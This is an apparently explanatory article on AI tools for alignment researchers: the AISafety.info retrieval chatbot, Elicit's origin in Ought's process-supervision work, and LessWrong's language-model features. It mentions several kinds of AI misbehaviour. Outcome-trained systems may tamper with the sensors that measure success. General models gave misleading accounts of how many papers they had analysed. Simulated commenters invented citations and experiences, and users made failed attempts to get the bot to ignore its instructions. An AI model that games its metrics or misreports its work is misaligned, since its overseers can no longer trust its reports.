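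When someone asks the question about Christiano, the program embeds it with the same model and looks for the blocks whose embeddings point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's embedding, d is the block's embedding, n is 1,536, and ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when q and d point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If embeddings had only two entries, a question at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 against a block at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against a block at (1, 0), so the first block would rank higher. The ARD has roughly 400,000 blocks, and the program keeps the k with the highest scores.

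It then writes a prompt, which contains the chosen blocks, the question, and instructions on how to cite. The size of k depends on the context window. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model that OpenAI opened to programmers in March 2023, had a window of 4,096 tokens, and the prompt and the answer had to share it. AlignmentSearch also included the user's last four questions and the bot's previous answer, so that a conversation would flow. Apart from the total, the figures in this budget are estimates:

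| Use of the window | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Instructions | 250 |
| Last four questions | 120 |
| Previous answer | 350 |
| New question | 30 |
| Room for the new answer | 500 |
| Left for blocks | 2,846 |
| Total | 4,096 |

At 250 tokens per block, this leaves room for 11 blocks, or 13 on the first question, when there is no conversation history. Eleven blocks hold about 1,600 words from the literature, about one part in 37,000 of the ARD. GPT-4's smaller version, with about twice the window, would have had room for around 27. A window of a million tokens, which several commercial models now have, would hold some 4,000 blocks, still only about 1% of the collection. With a larger window, the search can therefore be less precise, but it is still needed.

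Finally, the model writes its answer, with a numbered citation beside each claim that links to the source. For the Christiano question, a reader would ideally get a paragraph on his views, with links to the posts it came from. The students described the output as somewhere between summary and synthesis. They also offered a mode that showed only the raw search results, which may suit researchers better because they usually need to read the original anyway.

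The search does not use the conversation history in the prompt. If the user follows up with "has he changed his mind?", the search uses an embedding of only those words, which mention neither Christiano nor interpretability, and will return blocks about people changing their minds. To avoid this, one of the other bounty teams had a model rewrite each follow-up as a question that makes sense on its own. According to *Chatbot with Your Data*, AISafety.info adopted this feature when it merged the prototypes, along with another team's suggested follow-up questions and detailed citations.

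### What AISafety.info added

markov (2023), in *AI Safety Chatbot*, announced the merged chatbot on LessWrong on 22 December 2023. It built on AlignmentSearch and kept the same basic method, with a smaller and more selective ARD behind it. The volunteers' loading program checked that each article's author, date and similar fields were valid, and stored the articles in an ordinary database. A second one, Pinecone, held the embeddings.

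Most of the changes were meant to make the answers easier to read. Users could choose among three levels of complexity, which changed the instructions to the model but not the blocks the search returned. Beginners and experts therefore received answers based on the same evidence, though an expert would often want different evidence, such as a technical report instead of an introduction.

The volunteers also wrote one-sentence definitions of the field's common jargon. The program added these to each answer as it appeared, so readers could move the pointer over a phrase like "Goodhart's law" to see what it meant (a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it). Below the answer, the bot offered related questions that people had already answered by hand. An editor had checked these human-written answers, and a darker background marked them.

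markov hoped the project would suit newcomers as well as researchers and engineers who wanted to get up to speed on a topic. Stampy's developers describe the whole project on their code page as "a platform for educating people about AGI safety". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The project, which raises money as Stampy's AI Safety Info, calls the chatbot an automated distiller for the "long tail" of questions too uncommon for its editors to cover. This division of labour is sensible for a reference site, but it means the bot has to handle the questions on which the collection is likely to be thinnest.

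The bot launched on GPT-3.5-turbo and still used it in April 2024, when a developer expected to switch it to Anthropic's Claude 3 soon. By that summer it was running on Claude. The developer thought the bot would at first be useful for accessing existing knowledge, and said the team could write a different prompt for researchers who wanted help with brainstorming. Researchers could ask for a private link to a version that let them choose the model and write their own instructions. The team kept this version private because anyone with the link could run up the team's bill.

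### How good the answers were

The McGill students who built AlignmentSearch reported a "massive boost" over ChatGPT without any special prompt. They judged its results as good as or better than those of GPT-4 and Bing's search chatbot, both of which used stronger models. They said this was a qualitative impression, and they did not list the questions they had compared or ask anyone else to judge the answers blind. People also tend to test a tool they have just built on questions they know its collection covers.

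A LessWrong user who spent a few minutes with the site concluded that it had trouble with basic questions. When asked why people think AI is an existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, it mentioned a self-improving superintelligence that turns people into paper clips, then noted that some consider the risk vague or unlikely. It then digressed into a definition of technical safety research and a remark that human power could grow quickly without more risk. The answer cited sources throughout but never explained why a superintelligence would turn people into paper clips.

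This is probably because RAG has the model work from short excerpts. The basic case for AI risk takes several steps, and authors lay it out over pages. The 150-word blocks that most resemble a question about existential risk are those that use the phrase often, and many of them discuss the idea in passing instead of arguing for it. A model that has to build its answer from these blocks can do worse than the same model answering from its training, which included many complete explanations.

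The students accepted the criticism and said they saw fewer such errors with the full dataset, which they had not yet put on the live site. The user had therefore tested a weaker version, and neither impression is good evidence of how well the full system worked. The students hoped that better embeddings and a technique called HyDE would also help. In HyDE, a model makes up an answer to the question, and the program searches for blocks that resemble that answer. This often works better than searching with the question itself, because a passage that answers a question usually shares more wording with another answer than with the question.

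Neither team appears to have published measurements of how well its chatbot works. In July 2023, *Chatbot with Your Data* listed more thorough benchmark testing as a needed improvement, and in December *AI Safety Chatbot* still listed better ways of evaluating prompts among the team's plans. Both teams planned to add thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A LessWrong commenter suggested that users of one of the bots could type their complaints to it, since the team kept logs. The team did log everything, but had no process for finding the complaints.

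A useful test would have taken fairly little work. Someone could have written a hundred questions, marked the passages that answer each, and counted how often the search found at least one of them. That would have separated failures of search from failures of writing. Readers could then have compared the bot's answers with a plain chat model's, without knowing which was which. A hundred questions would have revealed only large differences, though. If readers had preferred the bot on 55 of them, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 45% to 65%, which includes a tie.

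The closest thing to an evaluation is *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a contributor's undated notes on screen recordings of visitors to AISafety.info between early June and early August 2024. The contributor watched every recording that involved the bot. Much of the early use came from the site's developers. Many outside visitors left almost immediately. Some clicked a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, but fewer went on to a second question.

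Some visitors asked real questions. Someone in São Paulo asked why a superintelligent AI wouldn't just rewrite its own objective. A game programmer in Cape Town wanted advice on moving into safety work. A user in Iowa asked whether anyone had considered maximising "non-zero sum-ness" as a principle for alignment, and had to rephrase the question several times before the bot understood. The contributor thought all three answers were satisfactory. A few people used Spanish or Chinese, apparently without trouble. Casual attempts to make the bot ignore its instructions failed.

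The faults were mostly small. The bot sometimes introduced itself as Claude, and in one reply it wrote the user's next question. Some questions, including one about whether AI would kill everyone, produced an error message or no reply. The most serious fault came from the conversation summary that the program passed to the model, which wrongly included the question the user had just asked. Replies then began "Based on the sources provided" when the program had provided none. Someone who saw only the reply would have had little reason to doubt it, because it read like an answer drawn from the literature. The contributor traced nearly all the odd behaviour to the summary error and had worked out a fix.

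These notes give one insider's judgement of whether the answers seemed satisfactory. The contributor did not check whether each cited source supported the claim beside it, so the notes are better evidence about the audience than about the accuracy of the answers. The outsiders they describe are curious people and possible newcomers to the field, and nobody in the notes is recognisably an alignment researcher looking something up for work.

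### Where the method fails a researcher

Newcomers usually ask questions that many people have already answered in writing. Researchers are more likely to ask about recent, disputed or unexplored topics, which RAG handles less well.

The simplest problem is that the chatbots can miss recent work. AlignmentSearch's copy of the ARD stopped in June 2022, so when the site opened it had nothing on ChatGPT, which came out that November, or the discussion that followed. The students planned daily or weekly updates. AISafety.info announced that its bot would always have newer information, but a user later asked whether it was still up to date because it seemed to have no information on some of the field's current websites. By then the public copy of the ARD had stopped changing, though the bot had its own database, which may have been more current. Comments were missing altogether, so if Christiano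 had changed his mind about interpretability in a reply under someone else's post, the bot would not find it.

A cosine search also returns the k nearest blocks, however distant, unless the builders set a minimum score. Without one, the model receives 11 passages and instructions to answer from them, even if none is relevant. A good model may respond that the passages don't address the question, but a weaker one tends to write a fluent answer based on them anyway.

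Repetition is less obvious. The program scores each block separately, so if ten authors make the same point in similar words, their ten blocks will all score highly and fill the window. The ARD invites this, since it includes newsletter summaries alongside the papers they summarise. The answer then rests on a single idea with ten citations, which looks like strong agreement. Meanwhile, the one post that objects may have ranked twelfth. A standard remedy is to choose blocks one at a time and penalise each candidate for resembling those already chosen:

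score(d) = λ cos(q, d) − (1 − λ) max cos(d, s)

The maximum is over the blocks s already chosen, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to relevance relative to variety. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the program has already chosen one block. A near-copy of that block with a relevance of 0.90 and a similarity to it of 0.95 scores 0.345. A dissenting passage with a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.50 scores 0.41, so the program chooses it first. Neither team mentioned using a step like this.

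Other questions need more than a few passages. Finding the unanswered objections to a proposal, for example, requires reading all the objections and all the replies, but the blocks that best match the question will be ones that mention unanswered objections. Having the model plan several searches helps, and ArthurB had suggested having it list search queries before answering. But the model still receives only a small sample of the text, which cannot show that an objection has no reply. ArthurB said he wanted the result to interpolate over a list of common questions, not reproduce how a person thinks. That suits someone who needs the standard reply to a common worry, but not a researcher who already knows that reply and wants to know whether it is right.

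When nobody has written about a question, the search returns passages on the nearest topics, and the model either stretches them to fit or answers from its training. The links then lead to real articles about something slightly different. Citations help because a careful reader can open them and see the mismatch. But checking 11 passages takes about as long as reading the results of an ordinary search, so the chatbot saves the least time on the questions that matter most to a researcher.

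### The chatbot in 2026

At launch, the bot always wrote its own first reply and offered human-written answers afterwards. The contributor who watched the recordings saw a visitor type "What is instrumental convergence?" and receive a generated answer, although editors had already written one, and suggested that the program recognise such matches. By March 2026, AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* described the bot as giving the editors' answer when one exists and generating its own only otherwise. The page also warned that the bot sometimes makes things up, and advised readers to check the sources when in doubt.

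Stampy's AI Safety Info had meanwhile run short of money. Its undated appeal for donations, *Keep Stampy Alive*, described the project as "about to die". A skeleton crew was spending $6,000 a month, half the usual amount, and had promised to finish an improved chatbot that would satisfy MIRI. With more money, the crew would also make the bot "actually useful as an epistemic rationality assistant" (an aid to clear thinking), which suggests the team did not yet consider it one. The goal was $40,000, enough for three or four months at the usual rate. By May 2026 the appeal had raised $395.

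## Elicit and its origin in Ought's alignment work

Elicit, a program for finding and comparing research papers, began as an alignment project at Ought, a nonprofit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher who wanted machine learning to help people think. Investors have put $31 million into Elicit since 2023, and its users are mostly academics and life-science companies.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave Ought $525,000 in May 2018, then $1 million in 2019 and about $1.6 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy made the first grant partly because Paul Christiano, then its technical adviser, was excited by the plan, according to its *Ought — General Support (2018)*. Christiano also donated his own money to Ought.

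### Checking the steps

Ought's first idea was factored cognition, breaking hard reasoning into many small, mostly independent pieces. In Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, the team gave the example "Was this a double-blind study?" A program can split this into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. It can then break the first question down into whether there was a placebo, and eventually into whether a particular paragraph states that there was. A small model can answer that last question and point to the relevant phrase, and a person can check the answer in seconds.

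The example works well because methodologists settled long ago what counts as blinding. Ought had no such standard for its early experiments, in 2018 and 2019, and had to choose what people should reason about, such as essays, exam questions or film reviews. When an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the method or the task was at fault. Ought then moved to forecasting, decided that good forecasts depended mostly on the research behind them, and began building a research assistant.

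The second idea, from Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), concerns how people train and judge AI systems. The paper compares two ways of building an AI business adviser. Supervising outcomes means training it on the returns from past decisions, so that it learns to choose whatever made money. Supervising process means training it to choose what a well-informed supervisor would approve in advance, after looking at the reasoning. Similarly, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before its launch because they understood its parts and how they fitted together.

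Ought believed that process mattered for alignment for two reasons. First, outcome data are hard or impossible to get for some of the most important tasks, including alignment research, AI policy and forecasts over decades, so training on outcomes would improve AI fastest at things like persuasion, where feedback arrives quickly. Second, a capable system trained to score well may find ways to raise its score that its designers would strongly object to, such as tampering with the sensors that measure success. Such behaviour is harder to hide if designers understand what each part of the system does and why.

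Ought conceded that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any single measure, and that end-to-end systems had already beaten more structured ones in vision and language. It wanted to make process-based systems competitive before the field settled on end-to-end training.

A commenter on Ought's essay suspected that people's limited time for supervision might be better spent specifying the desired outcome than improving complicated modular processes. In the question-and-answer session, someone worried that the small models could themselves be misaligned, and that the assembled system might be very effective at the wrong thing. Ought replied that smaller models have less room for hidden scheming and that narrow tasks are easier to test. This is a reasonable answer about the individual models and tasks, but it doesn't show that combining their results gives the right answer.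 Everyone agrees on the sub-questions for blinding, but alignment researchers who disagree about whether a training method would produce a deceptive model often disagree about which sub-questions matter.

There is some evidence that supervising steps need not reduce performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that rewarding each step gave significantly better results on a set of mathematics problems than rewarding final answers, even when performance was measured by final answers. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a competent reader can usually tell whether a step is valid. Alignment researchers also kept discussing the idea. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces it through an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who cited Ought but credited mainly Christiano, and a later note there gives it a newer name, "myopic optimization with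 non-myopic approval".

### A literature review in April 2022

Elicit was meant to show that a useful product could work this way. Ought began with literature reviews because researchers wanted help with them and because systematic reviewers had already written down many of the steps. *How to use Elicit responsibly* (Ought, 2022) describes the sequence of steps Elicit followed as of 25 April.

1. The program dropped words like "the" and "of" and sent the remaining keywords to Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. It fetched the titles and abstracts of the top 1,000 results.
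2. A small version of GPT-3 ranked them by relevance to the question, and a second model, fine-tuned for the purpose, ranked them again. The program kept the best eight.
3. For each of the eight, a large version of GPT-3 wrote a sentence on what the abstract implied about iron and fatigue. Ought had fine-tuned it on roughly 2,000 examples.
4. The results appeared as a table with one paper per row. Users could add columns for details such as the number of participants or the dose, which other models filled in. A simpler program, which looked only at which words occurred, marked randomised trials.
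5. Opening a paper brought up later work that was likely to criticise its methods.

Users could also star useful papers and ask for similar ones, which the program found by following citations forwards and backwards from the starred papers. The sequence ended with the table, from which users drew their own conclusions. Separate tools could rephrase and summarise text, and one researcher combined them with the table to compile a review for publication.

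The alignment chatbots combine passages from many authors into one answer. Elicit answered the same question separately for each paper, so a dissenting paper that reached the top eight kept its own row. Ten similar papers could still rank above it and keep it out of the top eight.

The one-sentence takeaways were hard to get right. When Ought showed GPT-3 only a few examples, the sentences were often irrelevant and sometimes made claims that the abstract did not support. In *The Plan for Elicit* (2022), Ought called this a case of "capable but unaligned", since the model had the whole abstract and could have copied its best sentence. Fine-tuning made the sentences more relevant but at first produced more unsupported claims. Better training examples reduced them, and a team member estimated the remaining misrepresentations at about 10%, which they called "obviously still unacceptable". The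 failure was useful for an alignment group to study because people could check the takeaways against the abstract.

Ought told users to treat Elicit's output as 80–90% accurate. At that rate, if errors are independent, a set of eight takeaways is entirely correct only 17% to 43% of the time. Ought therefore asked users to open each row and read the abstract or the full paper, and to search for both sides of a question. It renamed the column "Answer to your question" to "Takeaway from abstract" because the old name sounded too strong. For some of the extra columns, Ought prompted the model to indicate when a paper did not mention something. Users could mark answers as right or wrong, and contractors tested samples.

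These checks tested whether Elicit reported a paper faithfully. They did much less to show whether the paper itself was reliable, since Elicit summarised bad studies the same way as good ones. They also could not reveal papers that the search had missed. One user who tried questions in a familiar field found that several expected studies did not appear, and asked what Elicit was searching.

The workflow was also simpler than the theory behind it. Ought's engineers had fixed the order of its subtasks, about ten in all, in advance, whereas Ought had hoped in its essay that a system would eventually work out for itself how to divide a task.

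### The Interactive Composition Explorer

In October 2022, Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a free Python library for programmers who wanted to try their own ways of dividing up tasks (Ought, 2022). Ought was already using ICE in its work on Elicit. The accompanying tutorial, *Factored Cognition Primer*, uses the word "recipe" for a program that divides up a task (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022).

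One recipe answers a question about a paper. It prompts a model to judge whether each paragraph, taken separately, answers the question, and records the probability of "Yes". The model then answers the question using the highest-scoring paragraphs. The tutorial's example paper describes a trial of mass antibiotic treatment for young children in Africa, and the question is what population the researchers studied. The opening paragraph scores about 0.02 and a later one about 0.47.

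ICE runs these calls in parallel and saves a trace, which is a diagram of every step. Clicking on a step shows its inputs, output and exact prompt. This helps programmers tell whether a wrong answer came from choosing the wrong paragraphs or misreading the right ones.

Recipes can also run with a person in place of the model, or with a person who sees the model's answer as a suggestion. This helps show why a final answer is wrong, which had been hard to tell in Ought's early experiments. If careful people answer every sub-question correctly and the final answer is still wrong, the question was divided badly, and a better model won't fix that.

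Ought hoped that other researchers would contribute recipes. By May 2025, the code had 549 stars and 68 forks on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. That is respectable for a research library, though many people who star a project never run it. The latest change to the code was in April 2025.

### Why forum arguments fit badly

Neither Elicit's table nor the paper recipe suited conceptual alignment research well. If a researcher asked, "Would training models to debate each other make them honest?", the search would miss most of what people have written about this on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, because Semantic Scholar indexes academic papers. If it did find a forum post, there would often be no abstract to summarise.

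The table would be a poor fit for alignment arguments even with perfect coverage. Its extra columns record details such as participants and doses, which an argument does not have. A one-sentence takeaway can report that an author thinks debate would work, but the interesting part is usually a condition, such as the judge being able to spot a misleading argument. Takeaways from eight forum posts can show that people disagree, but the reader has to read all eight posts to find out who is right, whereas a reader comparing eight trials can give more weight to the large randomised ones.

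Ought acknowledged that Elicit worked best for questions of the form "What are the effects of X on Y?", and said it had focused on empirical research so that it could apply lessons from systematic reviewing. A commenter on a summary of its plans on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether Elicit might speed up AI development more than safety research. Ought answered that it would focus on supporting safety researchers, "especially conceptual research", but admitted, "We're not doing this very well today". It also paid for a collection of alignment research tasks.

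Elicit's roadmap included features closer to what conceptual researchers needed. These were planned for late 2022 onward and would let users search their own collections, extract the open research directions, rephrase them as questions, and check whether anyone had worked on them. Alignment researchers could have used them on the ARD.

Governance researchers were easier to serve. Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, wrote in 2021 that the team had to turn GPT-3 into a useful thought partner for fields like AI policy. One early task was sorting a spreadsheet of organisations into nonprofits, government bodies and companies, and a person can check each answer in a minute. Ought also worked closely with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that studies AI policy, whose researchers cited Elicit in three publications.

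### From nonprofit to company

In August 2022 Ought had ten people and was considering donations from users and a paid service for research organisations. It told the Effective Altruism Forum that, as a nonprofit, it did not have to make a commercially successful product. In the Q&A, a team member said research and product work were in tension, because what users needed most might teach the team nothing about alignment, and thought good choices would be harder "if we were a for-profit".

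In September 2023, Elicit became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company, and most of Ought's staff moved there. Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt approved the sale as an independent board with no conflicts of interest, after getting advice from nonprofit lawyers and an outside valuation. They reasoned that Elicit could now raise money and grow, and that the stake Ought received was worth having. Ought kept that stake but expected to do very little for the next few years. It may start work again if Elicit pays its investors well.

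The new company raised $9 million at once, nearly three times the total of Open Philanthropy's three grants. The investors Elicit named included people with expertise in AI alignment and a former head of the drug company Novartis. A later round raised $22 million at a $100 million valuation, and Elicit announced that it would "expand beyond academic research" to decisions in organisations of all kinds.

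### Elicit in 2026

As of October 2026, Elicit searches 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials. It now searches by meaning instead of keywords. A research agent gathers evidence from databases and users' uploaded documents, and produces reports, tables and analyses with citations. The home page advertises to drug companies, universities, medical device makers, governments and several other industries, and does not mention alignment research. Stuhlmüller writes in his Foresight Institute profile, "Our focus today is life sciences".

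Alignment does appear elsewhere on the company's site. An undated page, *Elicit and AI Safety*, lists support for technical alignment research among Elicit's intended uses, along with better AI policy and wiser behaviour in general. Elicit's careers page, *Shape the future of research*, states under the heading "Advance AI safety" that customers pay for truthful answers from language models, so alignment is part of how the company succeeds. This concerns how trustworthy Elicit's own answers are, which is a different aim from helping alignment researchers.

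In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Stuhlmüller said that the team relied heavily on process supervision when it was "young and naive", but that the case for the idea had largely held up. He described asking Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he asked how many papers they had really analysed, he got the kind of reply he has come to expect from general models, that they had not done all 100. He blamed training on results, because a reader who saw only the finished analysis would not have noticed that papers were missing.

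Elicit uses its own small programming language. The agent writes a program that might, for instance, screen every paper and then extract the same data from each, and ordinary software runs it. Byun said this means paper 9,999 gets the same treatment as paper 5. The program resembles an ICE recipe, except that a model now writes it, as Ought had hoped in 2022. This guarantees that each step ran, though a model can still misread a paper. The evidence is also an anecdote from the company selling the product.

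Independent testers have been more reserved. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of AI search tools for academic work, summarises comparisons between Elicit and the searches used for finished reviews. Elicit had higher precision (more of its results were relevant) but lower sensitivity (it missed more of the relevant studies). It also gave different results when a search was repeated. Its data extraction was more accurate for some fields and types of information than others, and according to the wiki, people still need to check it.

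Suppose, for example, that 100 relevant studies exist. Elicit returns 50 papers, 40 of them relevant, while a librarian's search returns 2,000, of which 95 are relevant. Elicit leaves far less to read but misses 60 studies. Someone new to the subject might gladly accept that, but it would ruin a systematic review. It would also hurt an alignment researcher checking whether anyone has answered an objection, since the answer may be in one of the missing studies.

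In Elicit's own test, published in July 2026, its search ranked ahead of five others on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with papers that experts had chosen as relevant. Elicit now serves the biomedical market, and a good score on these questions is weak evidence of how well it would find arguments about deceptive AI.

### Whether the broad product serves alignment better

Ought had plausible reasons for making Elicit a product. It had struggled to choose realistic tasks for its experiments, and a product supplied them, along with users who complained about wrong answers. The founders also hoped that customers who got used to AI systems that show their steps might demand the same from other companies, which would then adopt safer designs out of self-interest. Finally, better reasoning might help the people who decide how society handles advanced AI, most of whom work outside alignment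 research.

The hope of influencing other companies has had mixed success so far. The leading companies went on to build reasoning models trained heavily on results, and Elicit now runs on models that Stuhlmüller himself describes as trained on outcomes. He pointed to a recent Anthropic feature for structured workflows as a move in Elicit's direction, but Anthropic may well have had its own reasons, since any company whose agents skip papers has an incentive to fix that.

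The argument that Elicit moved away from its original users rests partly on Ought's own statements. In response to the worry that Elicit would speed up AI development, Ought said it would shift the balance toward safety by focusing on safety researchers, particularly conceptual ones. But Elicit's announcements in the summer of 2026 were about drug development, paper search and collaboration within research teams. When it became a company, it named OpenAI among the places where researchers used it. Without the promised focus, Ought's defence depends on its other claim, that better reasoning in general reduces the risk more than faster AI research adds to it, which is much harder to check.

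Conceptual alignment researchers never had a version of Elicit that suited them, so it is a little unfair to say they were left behind. In 2022, Ought could identify only about 8% of users as members of the rationality and effective altruism communities, the closest available proxy for conceptual researchers. Applied alignment researchers, whose papers are on arXiv, can use Elicit much as other machine-learning researchers can. Conceptual researchers could now upload a few hundred forum posts to the research agent and get part of what the 2022 roadmap described. They would have to choose the posts and work out the steps for judging an argument themselves, because nobody has yet written down such steps for alignment as medicine has for trials.

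## Language-model features on LessWrong and access for outside agents

Conceptual researchers could also look to the forums' operators for help. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, holds every post and comment in its own database and controls the pages where people read and write them. In 2024 its developers began adding language models to those pages. By 2026 they were also making it easier for authors and readers to use their own assistants, which changed who pays for the model and who decides what it does.

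### A chat window beside the posts

One early feature was a window for chatting with Claude, which two of the developers offered to testers in *Seeking Beta Users for LessWrong-Integrated LLM Chat*. One of them had tried using Claude for writing tasks, without much success. But because models could read a lot of text quickly and explain technical subjects well, the developer guessed that a model given relevant LessWrong material would be useful.

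A tester clicked a button in the corner of the page and typed a question. The program searched the forum using embeddings from OpenAI and passed relevant posts and comments to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the reply. Like the alignment chatbots, the program used RAG, but it also searched comments, which the Alignment Research Dataset lacked. It ranked results partly by karma, though the developer planned to give similarity of meaning more weight.

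Several testers wanted to use the window to find earlier work. One already spent a lot of time looking up related posts before publishing. Another hoped to find posts that explored similar topics under different names. A third planned to write about alignment and worried about missing old mathematical work that had been moved from an earlier forum and got little attention. One tester hoped the window would do for LessWrong posts what Elicit did for research papers.

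The program worked less well for these tasks than the testers hoped because it searched only once per chat, and Claude answered every later question from the results of that search. When an organiser of local meetups wanted several different reading lists, a developer advised starting a new chat for each.

Cost kept the trial small, because Lightcone paid for every call to Claude and had not worked out how to charge users. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price of $3 per million input tokens, a message carrying 50,000 tokens of forum posts would cost 15 cents, and a thousand such messages a day would cost about $55,000 a year. Some testers offered to pay at cost or to use their own Anthropic accounts, and one suggested connecting the window to a model on the user's own computer, but the developers had not set up any of these options. Later, when a reader asked how best to load LessWrong posts into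 a model, a developer offered the same prototype, saying that it probably needed checking and, as far as they remembered, still ran on Claude 3.5.

### Glossaries that the author approves

Later in 2024 the team released JargonBot, an experiment announced in *JargonBot Beta Test*. It drafted a glossary for a post without requiring questions from the reader. Whenever an author with at least 100 karma saved a draft post or pressed a button, JargonBot sent the draft to Claude. Claude listed terms readers might not know, wrote a short explanation of each, and guessed which were worth including.

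The author then saw a shortlist and could approve, edit or ignore each entry. Weaker candidates stayed hidden unless the author asked for them. By default, readers saw only approved terms, in slightly grey text where each first appeared, and could hover over a term to read its explanation. A label showed whether a person, a model or both had written the explanation. Readers could also reveal unapproved entries, after a warning that these were "AI slop that the author doesn't necessarily endorse".

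The developers soon stopped generating glossaries automatically because some people used LessWrong drafts for private writing that they would not want to send to Claude. The team apologised for not having thought of this. After that, authors had to press a button to get a glossary.

Some of the developer's colleagues saw little need for JargonBot, since they were happy to ask a chat model what a word meant. The developer replied that asking takes five to ten seconds, and that checking a definition in under a second is very different because the reader doesn't lose track of the sentence. This seems right for dense posts, where a reader may meet an unfamiliar term every few lines. The developer also hoped glossaries would help technical posts get noticed. Easier posts had an advantage because the developer could need five to ten hours to understand a difficult post well enough to recommend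 it to the site's readers.

The main danger of the glossary was wrong definitions. The developer expected the problem to get worse as models improved, because subtle errors are harder to notice than obvious ones, and thought it would be embarrassing for a centre of alignment discussion to rely on models and miss their mistakes. Having authors approve definitions is a sensible check, since they know best what they meant. But authors don't need the glossary themselves, and checking it adds a chore before publishing. Even the announcement's example, from a post on a new mathematical theory of agents, displayed a definition that the theory's author had not checked, and the developer warned that it might be wrong.

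### Simulated readers

The most popular idea among respondents to the 2022 survey was to have AI versions of their favourite researchers comment on drafts. Gwern, an independent writer well known on LessWrong, developed the idea in detail in *Virtual Comments*, after discussing it in August 2024 with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, and Rafe Kennedy.

Gwern thought that asking Claude or ChatGPT to criticise an essay usually produced flattery or obvious points, which anyone could get without LessWrong's help. But models are trained on a great deal of LessWrong text and can imitate the site's best-known writers, so Gwern proposed fine-tuning one on LessWrong's posts and comments, each with its author, date and karma, and then having it write the comments that particular people would leave on a new draft.

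The model would also see the author's own past comments. It would predict the karma of each virtual comment it wrote, and the program would discard those with low predictions to save the author time. The rest would appear under the draft, grouped into categories such as typos, confusing passages, related work and criticism. The author could reply to them or vote on them. The virtual comments would disappear when the author published the post.

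This would cost too much without prompt caching. For each token of its input, a language model computes many intermediate numbers that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with exactly the same text, the numbers for that part are identical, so the provider can store them after the first request and reuse them. The match has to start at the first token, so a program should put the material that stays the same at the beginning and the draft at the end.

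Gwern estimated that processing millions of tokens took up to a minute and cost about $1. Suppose new tokens cost $1 per million and cached ones cost 10 cents per million. The program sends a million tokens of forum posts and the author's past comments, then a 10,000-token draft, and asks for 20 comments in separate requests. This example leaves out the few cents for writing the comments.

| Requests | Without caching | With caching |
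|---|---|---|
| First comment | $1.01 | $1.01 |
| Each further comment | $1.01 | $0.10 |
| All 20 comments | $20.20 | $2.93 |
| 20 more after the author revises the draft | $20.20 | $2.03 |

The second round is cheaper still because only the draft has changed. But providers delete stored text after a while or charge to keep it, so an author who came back the next day might have to pay the full price again. A million tokens is also a small part of the forum, since the 2022 version of the ARD had 89 million. Gwern preferred fine-tuning for other reasons. He thought it would teach the model a lot about the site's subjects and, perhaps more importantly, make it more willing to judge than a chat assistant is. He suggested putting LessWrong's posts and comments into the cached prompt if fine-tuning proved infeasible.

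A harder problem is that the simulated readers would make things up. Habryka showed Gwern what models produced when he asked for comments with high scores. Good evidence is one reason comments earn high karma, and popular LessWrong comments often contain citations or personal experience, so the models invented citations and experiences. On a post suggesting that some technique might help, a simulated Gwern might reply that he had tried it over a hundred times and it had never worked, which would be very valuable if true. Gwern suggested sampling comments at a range of scores and picking the best, but doubted that there was an obvious way to get good comments without false claims. Limiting virtual comments to criticism of a post's argument would help, since an author can check such criticism without trusting the commenter.

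LessWrong does not appear to have built virtual comments, but the way it now works with authors' own assistants is a modest version of the idea.

### An agent in the draft

In March 2026 LessWrong replaced the program in which authors write their posts, and the developers described the change in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. An author can now set a draft so that anyone with the link can edit it, copy the link, and give it to an agent such as Claude Code or Codex. The agent fetches the draft and any open comment threads in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and links with simple symbols. It can then:

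- attach a comment to a passage, or reply to an existing comment
- replace, insert or delete text
- add a marked block of its own writing, labelled with the model's name
- add a small interactive program, such as a diagram that readers can adjust

The results appear in the editor while the author has it open. LessWrong instructs agents to make suggestions that the author can accept or reject, unless the author asks for direct edits. Agents insert marked blocks directly because these are already labeled. An author can also restrict an agent's permissions to commenting and suggesting.

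Since the author may be typing at the same time, the agent has to quote the passage it is changing. If the quotation matches nothing or more than one place, the site rejects the change, and the agent should read the draft again. This prevents an agent from altering a paragraph that the author has just rewritten. Quoting also allows margin comments that show which sentence they refer to, which one researcher asked for in the 2022 interviews.

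LessWrong also gives agents a checklist for reviewing a draft. They should look for premises that the intended readers might dispute and claims that don't follow, and open each cited source to check that the draft represents it fairly. They should also imagine that an incisive LessWrong reader has dismissed the whole post because it failed to consider something, and work out what that was. This is close to Gwern's idea, without the fine-tuning or the imitation of real people. Agents are expected to give criticism that the author can check, not approval.

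The author now pays for the model through their own subscription, so Lightcone no longer bears the cost that limited the 2024 chat window. The author also chooses to send the draft to an AI company, which avoids JargonBot's mistake. But the choice of assistants was limited when the editor came out. The ChatGPT website could not connect to it, and users of Claude's website had to change a setting first.

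### Forum pages for programs

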